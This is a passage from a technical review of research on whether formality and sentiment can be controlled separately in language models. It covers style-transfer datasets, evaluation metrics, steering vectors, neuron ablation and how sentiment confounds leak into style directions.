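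CISR gives a very different result on the same sentences. Without a distractor, it scored above 90% on formal tone and 76% on polite tone, but only 51% on positive sentiment, which is about chance level. This is the most direct evidence from embeddings that the two can separate, and it suggests that a vector can encode formality but almost no sentiment. The test is small, with about ten pairs of sentences per feature, but the gap between 51% and more than 90% is too large to be due to chance alone.

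CISR's training to recognise authors probably explains the gap. People tend to spell and punctuate the same way from post to post, but their opinions depend on the topic, so sentiment does little to identify an author. Training a model to generate text does not favour discarding sentiment in this way, because both style and sentiment help predict the next word of a review. CISR shows that the two can be separated, but not that generative models separate them.

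## What rewriting experiments show about changing formality and changing sentiment

Text style transfer experiments come closer to answering the causal question than embeddings do, because the model writes new text and researchers can check whether making a text more formal also makes it more or less favourable. Few researchers have checked this, and most results concern whether formality can change while the overall content stays the same. The main exception is a 2026 count in which asking a model for informal wording changed the sentiment of 14% of sentences.

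### Keeping a claim and reversing it

The standard dataset for formality transfer is GYAFC, which Rao and Tetreault introduced in *Dear Sir or Madam, May I Introduce the GYAFC Dataset* (2018). It pairs informal sentences from the entertainment and relationships sections of Yahoo Answers with formal rewrites. For example, "Gotta see both sides of the story" was rewritten as "You have to consider both sides of the story". The advice is the same, so a system trained on such pairs can in principle change the formality without changing the claim.

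Sentiment transfer systems usually learn from unpaired Yelp reviews, using one set of negative reviews and one of positive reviews to learn to turn one kind into the other. Given "it was super dry and had a weird taste to the entire slice", one system wrote "The slice was moist and taste good." If the slice really was dry, the rewrite is false. *Don't Take This Out of Context!* (2023), a study of rewriting in context, describes sentiment rewriting as altering both content and intention. Toshevska and Gievska prefer to see it as adjusting the tone of a message. That description fits softening a complaint, but the Yelp task requires reversing the reviewer's verdict.

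Sentiment often depends on a single word, whereas formality is spread across the sentence. In *StylePTB*, Lyu, Liang and colleagues (2021) defined 21 small edits, such as changing the tense or replacing an adjective with its antonym, and tried to reproduce 50 sentiment rewrites from Yelp and 50 formality rewrites from GYAFC by combining them. Of the Yelp rewrites, 52% needed at most one edit. Of the GYAFC rewrites, 24% needed one edit and 48% needed several. The real difference may be larger or smaller, because a program wrote the Yelp rewrites and the researchers didn't count corrections to spelling and capital letters as edits.

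Rewriting for formality therefore gives even human writers many chances to change an evaluative word. One GYAFC worker turned "I've watched it and it is AWESOME!!!!" into "I viewed it and I believe it is a quality program." Another replaced "I am very dumb in my observation skills" with "I do not have good observation skills." Both rewrites keep the polarity but lose much of the force. The Lexus example, in which "awesome" became "very nice", also appears in the annotator instructions for *XFORMAL* (2021), a multilingual formality dataset. The instructions tell annotators to record it as a paraphrase and a change of punctuation, and don't mention the lost enthusiasm. A model trained on many such pairs could learn to treat restrained praise as part of formality.

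### What the usual measures miss

Researchers usually score rewrites in three ways. Attribute accuracy is the share of rewrites that a classifier assigns to the target style. Content preservation is the similarity between the original and the rewrite, often the cosine similarity of their embeddings. For fluency, researchers often use perplexity, which is lower when another language model assigns the text a higher probability.

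The "quality program" rewrite could do well on all three measures because it is formal, is about the same programme, and reads smoothly. The formality classifier doesn't measure how strong the praise is, and the fluency measure doesn't use the original. The content score should fall a little, but it would also fall for a harmless change of wording.

Content scores can wrongly rate a change of sentiment as preserving more meaning than a change of formality. In *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer*, Lai, Hangya and Fraser (2024) found a similarity of only 0.447 between "Sorry about that." and "I apologize for the inconvenience caused." They also note that "like" and "hate" lie close together in embedding space because both express an emotion. With the embedding model LaBSE, the similarity between original and rewrite averaged 0.75 when Llama 3 made informal sentences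 formal, and 0.76 when it tried to reverse the sentiment of reviews. The two tasks used different texts and many of the reversals failed, but a good measure of content should still have shown a larger loss for the attempted reversals.

Another reason for caution is that automatic scores can disagree with human judges. Rao and Tetreault's automatic score for meaning correlated with human ratings at only 0.33 in the entertainment section and 0.30 in the relationships section. *Evaluating the Evaluation Metrics for Style Transfer* (2021) found that the system a formality classifier ranks best is very often not the one people prefer.

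Human ratings of meaning are more trustworthy, but they don't separate changes in sentiment from other changes in meaning. On a scale from 1 to 6, raters gave the crowd workers' formal rewrites 4.57 for preserving meaning, and gave 4.85 to a program that only applied simple rules, such as fixing capitals and expanding contractions. The crowd workers lost more of the meaning because they changed more of the sentence.

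To test whether changing formality also changes sentiment, researchers have to score the sentiment of both the original and the rewrite. The score should be graded, because a positive or negative label would miss a shift from "awesome" to "very nice". It also shouldn't depend on formality, or removing exclamation marks may lower the score even when the sentiment hasn't changed.

### Scoring sentiment while formality changes

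Yu and colleagues, whose strict definition rejected most of GYAFC's "formal" sentences, did score sentiment separately. They had GPT-4o turn formal sentences into informal ones with five different prompts, and used a sentiment classifier to look for changes:

| What the prompt asked for | Sentiment changed | "Positive" changes | "Negative" changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal wording only | 14.0% | 18 | 10 |
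| A review with clear sentiment | 17.5% | 18 | 17 |
| Social media style with emotional reactions | 24.5% | 12 | 37 |
| Professional but warm and approachable | 21.5% | 7 | 36 |
| A real-time reaction with strong emotion | 20.0% | 24 | 16 |

Only the first prompt tests formality by itself, because the others include instructions about emotion or a particular tone. The counts imply 200 sentences per prompt, so the 14% has a margin of error of about five percentage points. The split of 18 to 10 could easily be chance, so it isn't good evidence that informal wording pushes sentiment in one direction.

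Yu and colleagues also don't define their labels for the two kinds of change. If "negative" means a shift towards criticism, the professional prompt usually had the opposite of its intended effect. The label may instead refer to negative sentences whose sentiment changed.

The 14% could be too high or too low as a measure of side effects. The experiment had no comparison with rewrites that kept the same formality, and almost any rewording of a nearly neutral sentence can change the label a classifier gives it. Counting label changes also misses praise that weakens but remains praise. Yu and colleagues call the pattern "sentiment softening" and attribute it to the emotional restraint of formal language. But their prompts made sentences less formal, so the count doesn't test whether making sentences more formal softens their sentiment.

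Reported examples of errors by GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, show that changing formality in either direction can also change sentiment. When asked to make a neutral sentence about Tony Blair's work as a peace envoy informal, the model added an accusation, writing of "shady Blair, just messing around as a peace envoy". It removed the exasperation from "good god how old are you" by rewriting it as "One may wonder about the age of the individual in question."

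### Describing the target style more precisely

Some of these changes come from how a prompt describes the target style. Yang and Carpuat studied rewriting where the user supplies an example of the desired style and the model has to infer the style from it. An earlier method, STYLL, has the model list adjectives that describe the example and then rewrite the text to match them. Yang and Carpuat instead told the model to analyse the example's register using Biber's framework. One version of their prompt also had the model contrast the example with the text to be rewritten.

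They tested the prompts on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. For informal sentences from GYAFC's entertainment section, the contrasting prompt reached the formal style 89% of the time, against 55% for STYLL, and scored 0.55 for preserving meaning, against 0.28. The meaning score estimates whether each text implies the other, so it should detect a reversed verdict better than cosine similarity does. Human rewrites scored 92% for formality and 0.88 for meaning, so the model came close to people on formality but lost much more of the meaning.

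STYLL may have done worse because of the adjectives it used. On a set of Reddit posts, its three most frequent descriptions were "sarcastic", "informal" and "humorous", and it also often used "opinionated" and "dismissive". The register prompts mostly produced "informal", "conversational" and "colloquial". A model that tries to sound dismissive will probably say something unfavourable. STYLL also added praise when it rewrote a post about the footballer Marco Verratti, calling him a "legend" and the "glue" of his team, which the original did not. The register prompts produced some emotional terms too, with "emotive" and "playful" among their 15 most common. Yang and Carpuat argue that register descriptions are less likely to alter meaning, which fits their scores, but they did not measure sentiment.

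Better training data can also make rewrites much more formal without losing more of the meaning. Yu and colleagues built 3LF, a dataset with informal, casual and formal versions of the same sentences. They produced the informal and formal versions from the casual one, so that neither rewrite had to go from one extreme to the other. Training GPT-4.1-nano on 3LF instead of GYAFC raised its F1 score for informal-to-formal rewriting from 0.06 to 0.88. Human annotators judged that 85% of the outputs in the correct style kept their meaning, compared with 81% after training on GYAFC.

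But 3LF follows the same strict definition of formality, which includes hedges, and these may soften sentiment. "It appears that the meal was excellent" is a weaker claim than "The meal was excellent." A model that learns this kind of formality could weaken both praise and criticism, and the annotators might still judge the meaning to be the same.

### Controlling two attributes at once

A system that can set formality and sentiment separately should be able to produce every combination of them. In *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation*, de Langis, Koo and Kang (2024) tested combinations by training Llama 2 to continue short prompts rather than rewrite existing texts. They count sentiment as a style. A classifier for each target style scored the continuations, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring text more likely.

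When the targets were negative and informal, their best method produced negative text 65.9% of the time, informal text 76.7% of the time, and text that was both 60.25% of the time. If the two properties were statistically independent in the outputs, the last figure would be about

0.659 × 0.767 = 0.505

or 50.5%. Put another way, about 91% of the negative outputs were informal, compared with 48% of the others.

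The prompts and the training could both have contributed to this link, so it doesn't show that informality makes a model more critical. The prompts were the opening words of tweets, film reviews and Wikipedia articles, and both targets are probably harder to reach when continuing an encyclopaedia entry than a tweet. The training also rewarded the two properties together. One of the four other reward methods gave the opposite pattern, with both properties in 19% of outputs when independence would predict 30%, so the link depends partly on the training method.

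*Multi-Attribute Constraint Satisfaction via Language Model Rewriting* (2024) offers some evidence that style and sentiment can change separately in rewrites. The task is to rewrite Yelp reviews to chosen levels of sentiment and complexity, with 25 combinations in all. When the researchers sampled training pairs, most edits changed only one of the two attributes on average, so they had to select pairs specially to cover the rest. Complexity overlaps with formality but isn't the same, since a casual text can be hard to read.

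Other datasets with several attributes don't test whether a system can change formality and sentiment separately. *StylePTB* includes 32 combinations of its small edits, such as changing both tense and voice, but none that combines formality with sentiment. *SynDec* (2025) includes a test set for rewriting negative Elizabethan English as positive modern English. Because both attributes always change together, success on it can't show that a system controls them separately.

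### Steering vectors for single sentences

The experiments so far change a model's instructions or training. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022), Subramani, Suresh and Peters instead changed sentiment by adding vectors to the activations of GPT-2, an early and very small language model. For each sentence, they started with a vector of random numbers and repeatedly adjusted it to make GPT-2 more likely to produce that exact sentence, without changing the model's weights. When they added the finished vector at a middle layer, GPT-2 reproduced the sentence almost perfectly.

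To make a positive review negative, one experiment subtracted the mean vector of 100 positive sentences from the mean vector of 100 negative sentences, then added a multiple of the result to the review's own vector.

Subramani and colleagues say that sentiment often switches at a steering strength of 1.5, but their examples vary. Most sentences came out unchanged at 0.5 and 1. At 1.5, "the desserts were very bland" became "the desserts were very tasty", but "i highly recommend this place!" turned negative only at 2, when it became "i was very disappointed." A complaint about fries became positive at 0.5, and a sentence about a zero-star review never clearly became positive.

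Because these switches are sudden, a weak push along a formality direction might leave sentiment unchanged only because it leaves the whole sentence unchanged. A fair test for side effects has to use pushes strong enough to visibly change the formality.

Strong pushes can also make the output repetitive or change its topic. At a strength of 1.5, "the taste is excellent!" became repetitive text about a bitter taste, and "it was delicious!" became "it was a very bad night", which has the intended sentiment but is no longer about food.

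Subramani and colleagues did not test formality, but they tried 19 of the *StylePTB* edits at a strength of 0.25 and scored the outputs by the words they shared with a correct answer. Some high scores may come from copying the input. For example, replacing an adjective with its antonym scored 0.825, but an unchanged sentence would already share all but one word with the answer.

### Switching off neurons for a style

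Lai and colleagues looked for neurons, single numbers computed inside each layer of Llama 3, that respond to one style. They ran texts in two opposite styles through the model, listed the most active neurons for each style, and dropped any that appeared on both lists. An existing method for finding language-specific neurons keeps the shared neurons. When they applied that method to Democratic and Republican writing, the neurons found for each overlapped by nearly 95%, compared with about 25% for Chinese and English in earlier work.

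An overlap this large suggests that most of the selected neurons respond to something the two kinds of political writing share. It doesn't show whether formality and sentiment involve the same neurons, because Lai and colleagues compared only opposite ends of the same attribute. Answering that question would require comparing the neurons specific to informal text with those specific to negative text.

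They then asked Llama 3 to rewrite sentences with some of these neurons set to zero. The table shows the percentage of rewrites that a classifier placed in the target style:

| Rewrite | All neurons on | Original style's neurons off | Target style's neurons off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informal to formal | 80.0 | 80.5 | 76.3 |
| Formal to informal | 11.2 | 13.6 | 8.5 |
| Impolite to polite | 79.5 | 80.1 | 65.5 |
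| Polite to impolite | 14.8 | 19.4 | 9.3 |

Switching off the target style's neurons did the most damage in politeness, so at least some of these neurons help the model write politely. Switching off the original style's neurons helped, but by much less. In formality, the rise from 80.0% to 80.5% amounts to two or three of the 500 test sentences. Every version with neurons switched off was also less fluent.

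For sentiment, Lai and colleagues report that the full method, which adds a correction for fluency, raised success from 76.4% to 77.9% when making positive reviews negative, and from 52.8% to 54.7% when making negative reviews positive.

The evaluations covered only the attribute being changed, along with content and fluency, so they can't show whether switching off informal neurons also made the text more or less favourable. A score for the target style can miss other changes. In one example from the experiments, the altered model was asked for a polite version of "It's hot, open the window" and wrote "Do you mind if I open the window?" This is more polite, but the speaker is now the one who will open the window.

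## Style directions computed from model activations, and how sentiment gets into them

Subramani and colleagues had to optimise a separate vector for every sentence before averaging the vectors to steer GPT-2. Most researchers now skip that step and average the activations a model computes as it processes a text. This makes a style direction easy to obtain, but the direction also captures every other average difference between the two sets of texts being compared, including any difference in sentiment.

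### From labelled texts to a steering vector

Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues (2024), in *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models*, used the difference of means to compute vectors for sentiment, emotion and Shakespearean English. They ran labelled texts through Alpaca-7B, an early open chat model, and compared the mean activation for each style with the mean for all the other texts in its dataset. They then used the vectors at layers 18 to 20 to steer the model's answers to new questions.

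They also tried the older method of optimising vectors one sentence at a time, which took about 150 hours for the Yelp reviews and produced 470 usable vectors per layer. Recording activations took at most 8 hours for a whole dataset, and the activation-based vectors had a stronger effect on sentiment.

Konen and colleagues count sentiment as a style, and most of their results concern sentiment and emotion. Steering changed the answers to subjective prompts such as "Describe a piece of artwork", but barely changed answers to factual ones such as "Who painted the Mona Lisa?" A test for side effects on sentiment therefore needs prompts that leave room for an opinion. If a researcher steers formality and asks only for capital cities, the sentiment will probably stay neutral even if the formality direction also contains sentiment.

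The only writing style they tested was Shakespearean English. When they steered the model towards it and asked for a definition of happiness, the answer described a soul "freed from the bondage of sorrow" that "duly commends itself to the Lord". The modern version mentioned neither sorrow nor God. The training texts were Shakespearean passages and their modern translations, so a difference in topic between the two sets can't easily explain this. The model may associate archaic English with religion. A style direction can thus change other properties either because the sample was unbalanced or because the model links those properties to the style, and better sampling fixes only the first problem.

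Konen and colleagues used classifiers to score sentiment and emotion. Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, tested whether people notice the effects of steering. They steered a version of Llama 3 towards six emotions and collected over 7,000 ratings from 190 people. A moderate steering strength of about 0.15 reliably intensified the target emotion and kept the text comprehensible. Steering strength accounted for about 62% of the otherwise unexplained variation in ratings for disgust and 54% for fear, but only 4% for surprise. Their definition of style is broad enough to include formality and politeness, but they tested only emotion.

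### How an unbalanced sample adds sentiment

A simple model shows how sentiment gets into a formality direction. Suppose that the activation for a text is

h = base + f·u + s·w

Here f is 1 for a formal text and 0 for a casual one, and s is +1 for a positive text and −1 for a negative one. The vectors u and w are the true formality and sentiment directions. The average over formal texts is base + u + (mean s in formal texts)·w, and the average over casual texts is base + (mean s in casual texts)·w. Subtracting the second from the first gives

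v = u + (mean s in formal texts − mean s in casual texts)·w

The base always cancels, but sentiment cancels only if its average is the same in both sets.

Suppose that 70% of the formal texts and 40% of the casual ones are positive. The mean of s is then 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 for formal texts and 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 for casual ones, so

v = u + 0.6w

If u and w are perpendicular unit vectors, the cosine between v and w is 0.6 / √(1 + 0.36) = 0.51. Since the model in this example represents formality and sentiment in perpendicular directions, the overlap comes entirely from the choice of texts. Adding v once to the activations makes a text more formal and also moves it 30% of the way from negative to positive.

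More texts don't help, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of u + 0.6w. *Is Sentiment Banana-Shaped?* (Lyngbaek, Feldkamp and colleagues, 2026) computes sentiment directions from text embeddings and states the method's assumption that averaging should reduce everything except the target property to zero-mean noise. In the example, sentiment has a different mean in each set, so averaging doesn't remove it.

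The overlap looks even larger if a researcher computes the sentiment direction from the same collection. With equal numbers of formal and casual texts, 64% of the positive texts and 33% of the negative ones are formal. The difference of means for sentiment is then 2w + 0.30u. Its cosine with u + 0.6w is 0.64, although the true cosine between u and w is zero.

Konen and colleagues found a confound of this kind. When they steered Alpaca towards positive sentiment with a vector from Yelp reviews and asked about family life in 1980, the answer described a delicious breakfast, home-made lunches and a great variety of dinners. They attribute the food to the restaurant reviews, but both the positive and the negative reviews were about restaurants, so the subtraction should have cancelled most of it. Perhaps happy customers write about the food and unhappy ones about the service, so that food differs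 between the two sets as sentiment does in the example.

Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, introduced a confound to measure how much it harms steering. They computed vectors for ten concepts from AxBench, a steering benchmark, using a variant of the difference of means that subtracts the average of all the concepts. They repeated this with about 90% of the examples taken from one of five topic groups. With the skewed examples, the cosine between the steering vector and the topic direction reached 0.849, so the topic accounted for 72% of the vector's squared length. The steering score, which combines concept, relevance and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2, fell from 0.565 to 0.306. The confound was topic, but the derivation above applies to any second property, including sentiment.

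*Understanding and Mitigating Dataset Corruption in LLM Steering* (2026) compares several forms of dataset corruption. Random or mislabelled examples did not systematically change the steering vector's direction, but examples of another behaviour did. Replacing the ordinary mean with one that resists outliers only partly corrected the angle. This replacement would probably help even less with sentiment, because neither praise nor criticism is an outlier in a collection that is 40% or 70% positive.

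### Balancing the texts or projecting sentiment out

The cleanest remedy is to collect texts in all four combinations and take the formal–casual difference separately for each polarity:

v = ½ [(formal positive − casual positive) + (formal negative − casual negative)]

Each term is an average activation. In the simple model, sentiment cancels inside each pair of brackets and v equals u. The same principle applies to images. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Text Embedding Interpolation for Continuous Image Steering* (2026) describes an age direction that also changed gender, because the prompts for older people mostly described men. Balancing the prompts was the remedy.

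Casual and formal texts can have the same share of positive labels and still differ in how strong their sentiment is. Suppose that half of each set is praise and half is criticism. Criticism scores −1 in both registers, but praise scores 1.2 when casual and 0.8 when formal. The mean of s is then 0.1 for casual texts and −0.1 for formal ones, so the direction contains −0.2w. Researchers can avoid this only by matching graded sentiment scores, not just labels.

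If formal writing softens praise and criticism equally, the two effects cancel in the average, so the balanced direction contains no softening. Adding this direction shifts every text's activations identically, so it can't make praise weaker and criticism milder at the same time. If a steered model does both, its later layers must be responsible. A researcher can look for this softening by comparing the two bracketed differences before averaging them.

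The other common remedy is projection, which removes the part of v that lies along the sentiment direction. If w has length 1,

v′ = v − (v·w)w

The result is perpendicular to w by construction. In the example, this turns u + 0.6w back into u. But suppose the model does link formality with sentiment, so that the true formality direction is 0.98z + 0.2w, where z is perpendicular to w. The unbalanced sample gives 0.98z + 0.8w, a balanced sample would give 0.98z + 0.2w, and projection gives 0.98z. Projection removes the 0.2w that belongs to formality along with the 0.6w that came from the sample.

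Projecting the sentiment direction w out of the formality vector may suit a developer who wants a chatbot to sound formal without changing its opinions. It is useless for measuring whether formality and sentiment overlap in the model, because it sets the measured overlap to zero regardless of the true overlap. Projection also requires a clean estimate of w. If w contains some formality, projecting it out weakens the formality vector too.

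In the planted-topic experiment, projecting out the known topic direction brought the steering score to 0.583, slightly above its value without the skew. Xenos and colleagues also proposed a filter that doesn't need topic labels and keeps directions along which examples of the target concept vary strongly and examples of the other concepts vary little. The filter reduced the cosine with the topic direction to 0.071 and gave a steering score of 0.543. Such a filter might remove sentiment from a formality vector if the comparison texts vary in sentiment, but like projection, it could also remove a genuine overlap between formality and sentiment.

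Some researchers use principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions of greatest variation, instead of subtracting averages, but this doesn't solve the problem. In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (2026), almost all of the tested models' correct answers to certain logic questions were "contradiction". A vector meant to improve their reasoning mainly pushed them towards that answer, and so did a vector from PCA.

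PCA can also fail to find the intended direction. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) considers an ideal case in which every positive example differs from its negative partner by the same vector. The difference of means recovers that vector exactly, but PCA on the differences finds nothing because they don't vary.

### Finding the sentiment direction

Researchers need a good sentiment direction to measure or remove sentiment. Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues found one in GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small open models (*Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, 2023). Their training texts followed the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it", with either positive or negative words in the gaps. The rest of the sentence is fixed, so formality can differ only through the choice of those words.

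They computed the direction in five ways, including difference of means, a probe and PCA. In the first layer of GPT-2, the cosines between the five resulting directions ranged from 0.73 to 0.99, compared with at most 0.024 between any of them and a random direction. Difference of means and the probe gave almost identical directions, with a cosine of 0.99. This agreement shows that the choice of method matters little, but it doesn't rule out a confound, because a confound in the shared training texts would affect all five directions.

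The direction also influences what the models write. Tigges and colleagues took pairs of texts with opposite sentiment and swapped only the part of the activation along the direction. When they used the difference-of-means direction, the swap reversed 82% of Pythia's predictions on the template sentences but only 17% on phrases from real film reviews. A direction they optimised for this purpose reversed 100% and 54% respectively. A later version of the paper, *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment* (Tigges and colleagues, 2024), reports that deleting the direction reduced accuracy on film reviews from 100% to 62% (guessing would give 50%). Deleting it only at commas reduced accuracy to 82%. A good deal of the information about sentiment is therefore on tokens with no sentiment of their own, so it matters which tokens a researcher averages.

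More recent studies look at emotions in general, which psychologists describe by valence, from unpleasant to pleasant, and arousal, from calm to excited. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) found that the main axis of variation among emotion vectors tracked human ratings of valence in two open models, as earlier work had found in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 with a correlation of 0.81. The quality of the axis depended on which model had written the stories used to compute it. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the representations of emotions in two models form a pattern resembling psychologists' maps of valence and arousal.

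A formality direction may also capture arousal. *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026), which finds a valence axis without positive and negative labels, warns that the usual positive–negative contrast mixes valence with arousal. Casual texts with exclamation marks probably express more excitement than formal ones, whether they praise or condemn. Steering toward formality could therefore also reduce excitement, and projecting out a pure valence direction would not prevent this.

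Lyngbaek and colleagues provide direct evidence that one sentiment direction works well in very different kinds of writing. They computed one direction from Danish hymns, fairy tales, Sylvia Plath's poems and Hemingway's prose, and another from Facebook posts. On Facebook posts, the literary direction's scores had a rank correlation of 0.66 with human ratings, almost the same as the 0.68 for the Facebook direction.

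A rank correlation tests only part of what readout independence requires, because it can't detect a constant gap in scores between hymns and Facebook posts. Lyngbaek and colleagues also used a text-embedding model rather than one that generates text.

They also found that neutral sentences lie off to one side of the straight line between negative and positive ones. Formal texts are often neutral reports and casual texts are often opinions, so a formality direction computed from them would include a shift from opinion to neutrality. Projecting out the positive–negative direction would not remove all of that shift.

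### What a cosine can show

The cosine between two directions is hard to interpret, even when both are carefully computed. Random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine of 1/64 if they are spread evenly across all dimensions, but real activations are much less evenly spread. *Cross-modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation* (2026) reports an average cosine of 0.75 between two random text activations from the middle layers of UniAR, a model that handles text and images.

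Subtracting two averages removes what all activations share, but the remaining variation may still be concentrated in relatively few directions. If it were spread over about 100 dimensions, the typical chance cosine would be 0.1, and a measured cosine of 0.2 would be only twice the chance level rather than more than ten times. The UniAR study accounts for this by dividing each cosine by the spread of a set of baseline cosines. Researchers could get a baseline for formality and sentiment by shuffling the labels and recomputing both directions many times.

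The cosine also depends on the choice of inner product, the rule for multiplying two vectors. The directions (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular under the ordinary inner product, because 1 − 1 = 0. If the first coordinate has a variance of 4 and the second a variance of 1, dividing each coordinate's contribution by its variance changes the inner product to ¼ − 1 = −0.75. Each squared length becomes ¼ + 1 = 1.25, so the cosine is −0.75 / 1.25 = −0.6.

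Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, studied which inner product to use when comparing directions. At the last layer, a model scores each possible next word by multiplying the activation by an output vector for that word. Stretching all the activations along some axes and shrinking the output vectors along the same axes would leave the model's predictions unchanged but change the angles between directions. The ordinary cosine between two directions therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale.

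The alternative that Park and colleagues propose is the causal inner product:

⟨a, b⟩ = aᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ b

Here γ is the output vectors of the words in the vocabulary, and Cov(γ) is their covariance, which measures how much they vary in each direction. The aim is to make causally separable concepts perpendicular. *When Language Representations Interact* (2026) defines two concepts as causally separable if changing one does not affect the distribution of the other.

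A causal cosine near zero is still weak evidence that formality and sentiment are separable. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a critique of this paper and a related one, argues that the perpendicular directions both papers report occur almost everywhere, even where they should not. One likely reason is that dividing by the covariance spreads the variation evenly over all dimensions, which pushes most cosines towards zero.

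The choice of examples also remains a problem. Park and colleagues' definition relies on pairs that differ in only one concept, and *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) notes that such pairs alone may not isolate that concept. "Awesome" and "very nice" differ in both formality and enthusiasm, and no inner product can separate formality from enthusiasm using that pair alone.

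### One style, several directions

All of this assumes that a single formality direction exists. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested when a difference of means captures a coherent direction. They steered the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 36 datasets of multiple-choice questions about personality and attitudes, none of them about formality. Steering made the intended answer less likely for about a third of the test questions, ranging from 3% to 50% depending on the dataset.

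Two measurements of the training activations predicted how well a steering vector would work. One was how closely the pairs agreed, measured by the cosine between each pair's difference and the average difference. The other was how cleanly the positive and negative examples separated along the vector. The thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) concludes that steering is unreliable when a straight line poorly approximates how the model represents the behaviour.

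Before steering with a formality direction, researchers could check whether the activation differences between paired sentences agree and whether the formal and casual sets separate cleanly, but neither check detects a confound. If every formal sentence in a dataset is also more restrained than its casual partner, the dataset will still pass both checks.

Braun and colleagues also computed vectors for the same behaviour from seven prompt formats, which differed, for example, in whether they included an instruction. The vectors worked about equally well, but the cosines between them ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Two usable formality vectors could therefore be almost perpendicular, and one might overlap with sentiment while the other did not, so the cosine between one formality vector and sentiment doesn't establish how formality in general relates to sentiment.

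Prompts can also introduce a confound directly. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, gave a model the same 10,000 instructions with and without a system prompt describing a style, and averaged the differences in activations to get a style vector. Topic cancels out because both sets contain the same instructions, but everything in the style description ends up in the vector. Their description of an optimistic style asks for "exclamation points, positive adjectives, and expressions of joy", so a vector based on it should contain emphatic punctuation as well as positive sentiment.

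Xu and Sheng built the vectors into the model's weights and tested eight styles: happy, sad, concise, verbose, Chinese, French, poetic and rap. GPT-4 judged that 95% of the answers from Llama 3 8B had the intended style. A system prompt scored 99% and had a higher quality score (7.62 against 7.13 out of 10), although Xu and Sheng describe their method as substantially better. The test was also lenient, since they told GPT-4 to say "no" only when an answer clearly lacked the style.

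The vectors did better when Xu and Sheng combined styles. Adding a pessimistic vector to a poetic one gave the intended mixture in 95% of answers, compared with 75% for system prompts on mixed styles. A sentiment-related vector and a style vector can therefore work together, but whether they are independent is unknown, because nobody scored the sentiment of answers steered only towards poetry, or how poetic the answers steered only towards pessimism were. One example suggests some overlap. When Xu and Sheng added only the pessimistic vector to a model that describes images, a plain description of a street corner became a passage, more literary than negative, about history "whispered only in lanterns and wind".

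### Comparing the same text with and without an adapter

Wang, Yao and Chen (2026), in *Causal-Steer*, tried to solve the contamination problem without matched pairs of texts. Instead of comparing formal texts with informal ones, they compare two versions of a model on the same text. The second version has an adapter, a small set of extra weights trained on texts in one style. The method has five steps:

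1. Train one adapter on formal texts and another on informal texts. Part of the training pulls the activations for texts in the same style together and pushes those for the opposite style apart.
2. Run the same input through the model with and without an adapter, average the activations over the generated tokens, and subtract.
3. Reverse the sign of the differences from the informal adapter, so that all the vectors point towards formality.
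4. Use PCA to keep only the few main directions of variation (eight is enough, according to Wang and colleagues).
5. Take the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the vectors, which a few extreme vectors barely affect.

The second step cancels the content of the input, but not what the adapter learned from its training texts. Suppose again that 70% of the formal texts and 40% of the informal ones are positive, and that each adapter reproduces the average formality and sentiment of its training texts. If the original model writes with formality f₀ and sentiment s₀, the formal adapter adds (1 − f₀)u + (0.4 − s₀)w. The informal adapter's contribution, with its sign changed, is f₀u + (0.2 + s₀)w. The average of the two is 0.5u + 0.3w, which has the same direction as u + 0.6w.

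Real adapters won't copy their training data so exactly, and the training in the first step might favour formality over sentiment. But that training rewards any difference that helps tell the two sets apart, including sentiment. PCA and the geometric median reduce noise and the influence of unusual texts, but they aren't designed to remove a sentiment shift present in nearly every vector.

Wang and colleagues tested the method on formality and on technical difficulty, which is one part of a technical register. GPT-4.1 scored the answers from 1 to 10. The difficulty scores below are for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model:

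| Method | More difficult | Less difficult | More formal | Less formal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, averaged over tokens | 8.00 | 2.85 | 6.83 | 2.30 |
| Interpolating between two fine-tuned models | 8.36 | 3.47 | 7.58 | 2.40 |
| Causal-Steer | 8.42 | 2.77 | 8.61 | 2.22 |

Causal-Steer has the widest range on both properties, but for difficulty its advantage over the plain difference of means is small. When Wang and colleagues removed the comparison with and without the adapter, the upper difficulty score fell only from 8.42 to 7.90. When they used just the last token instead of averaging over all tokens, the scores were 4.26 and 4.73, so steering no longer worked. The gain in formality is larger, but the formality vector came from 16,000 matched pairs of sentences, which GPT-4.1 had turned into answers to questions. The formality result therefore doesn't show whether the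 method works on formal and informal texts that differ in content.

Changing the difficulty also changed the claims. The model gave contradictory answers when asked whether electric and magnetic fields affect space and time. It said that they "do not directly change spacetime" when steered towards simplicity, but when steered towards difficulty it explained that electromagnetic energy enters Einstein's equations directly and helps to determine the curvature of spacetime. Difficult answers scored 8.59 for scientific accuracy and simple ones scored 6.85. The gap was wider with Llama 3.1 8B, where the scores were 7.44 and 4.06. Steering towards a simpler register could therefore also change an evaluation.

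Wang and colleagues also steered formality and difficulty together, and found that increasing either one tended to raise the score for the other. They attribute this to a natural link between advanced content and formal language. The vectors may reflect such a link, but the scoring may too, because the instructions to GPT-4.1 list sophisticated vocabulary and complex sentences as signs of formality, and technical answers are likely to have both.

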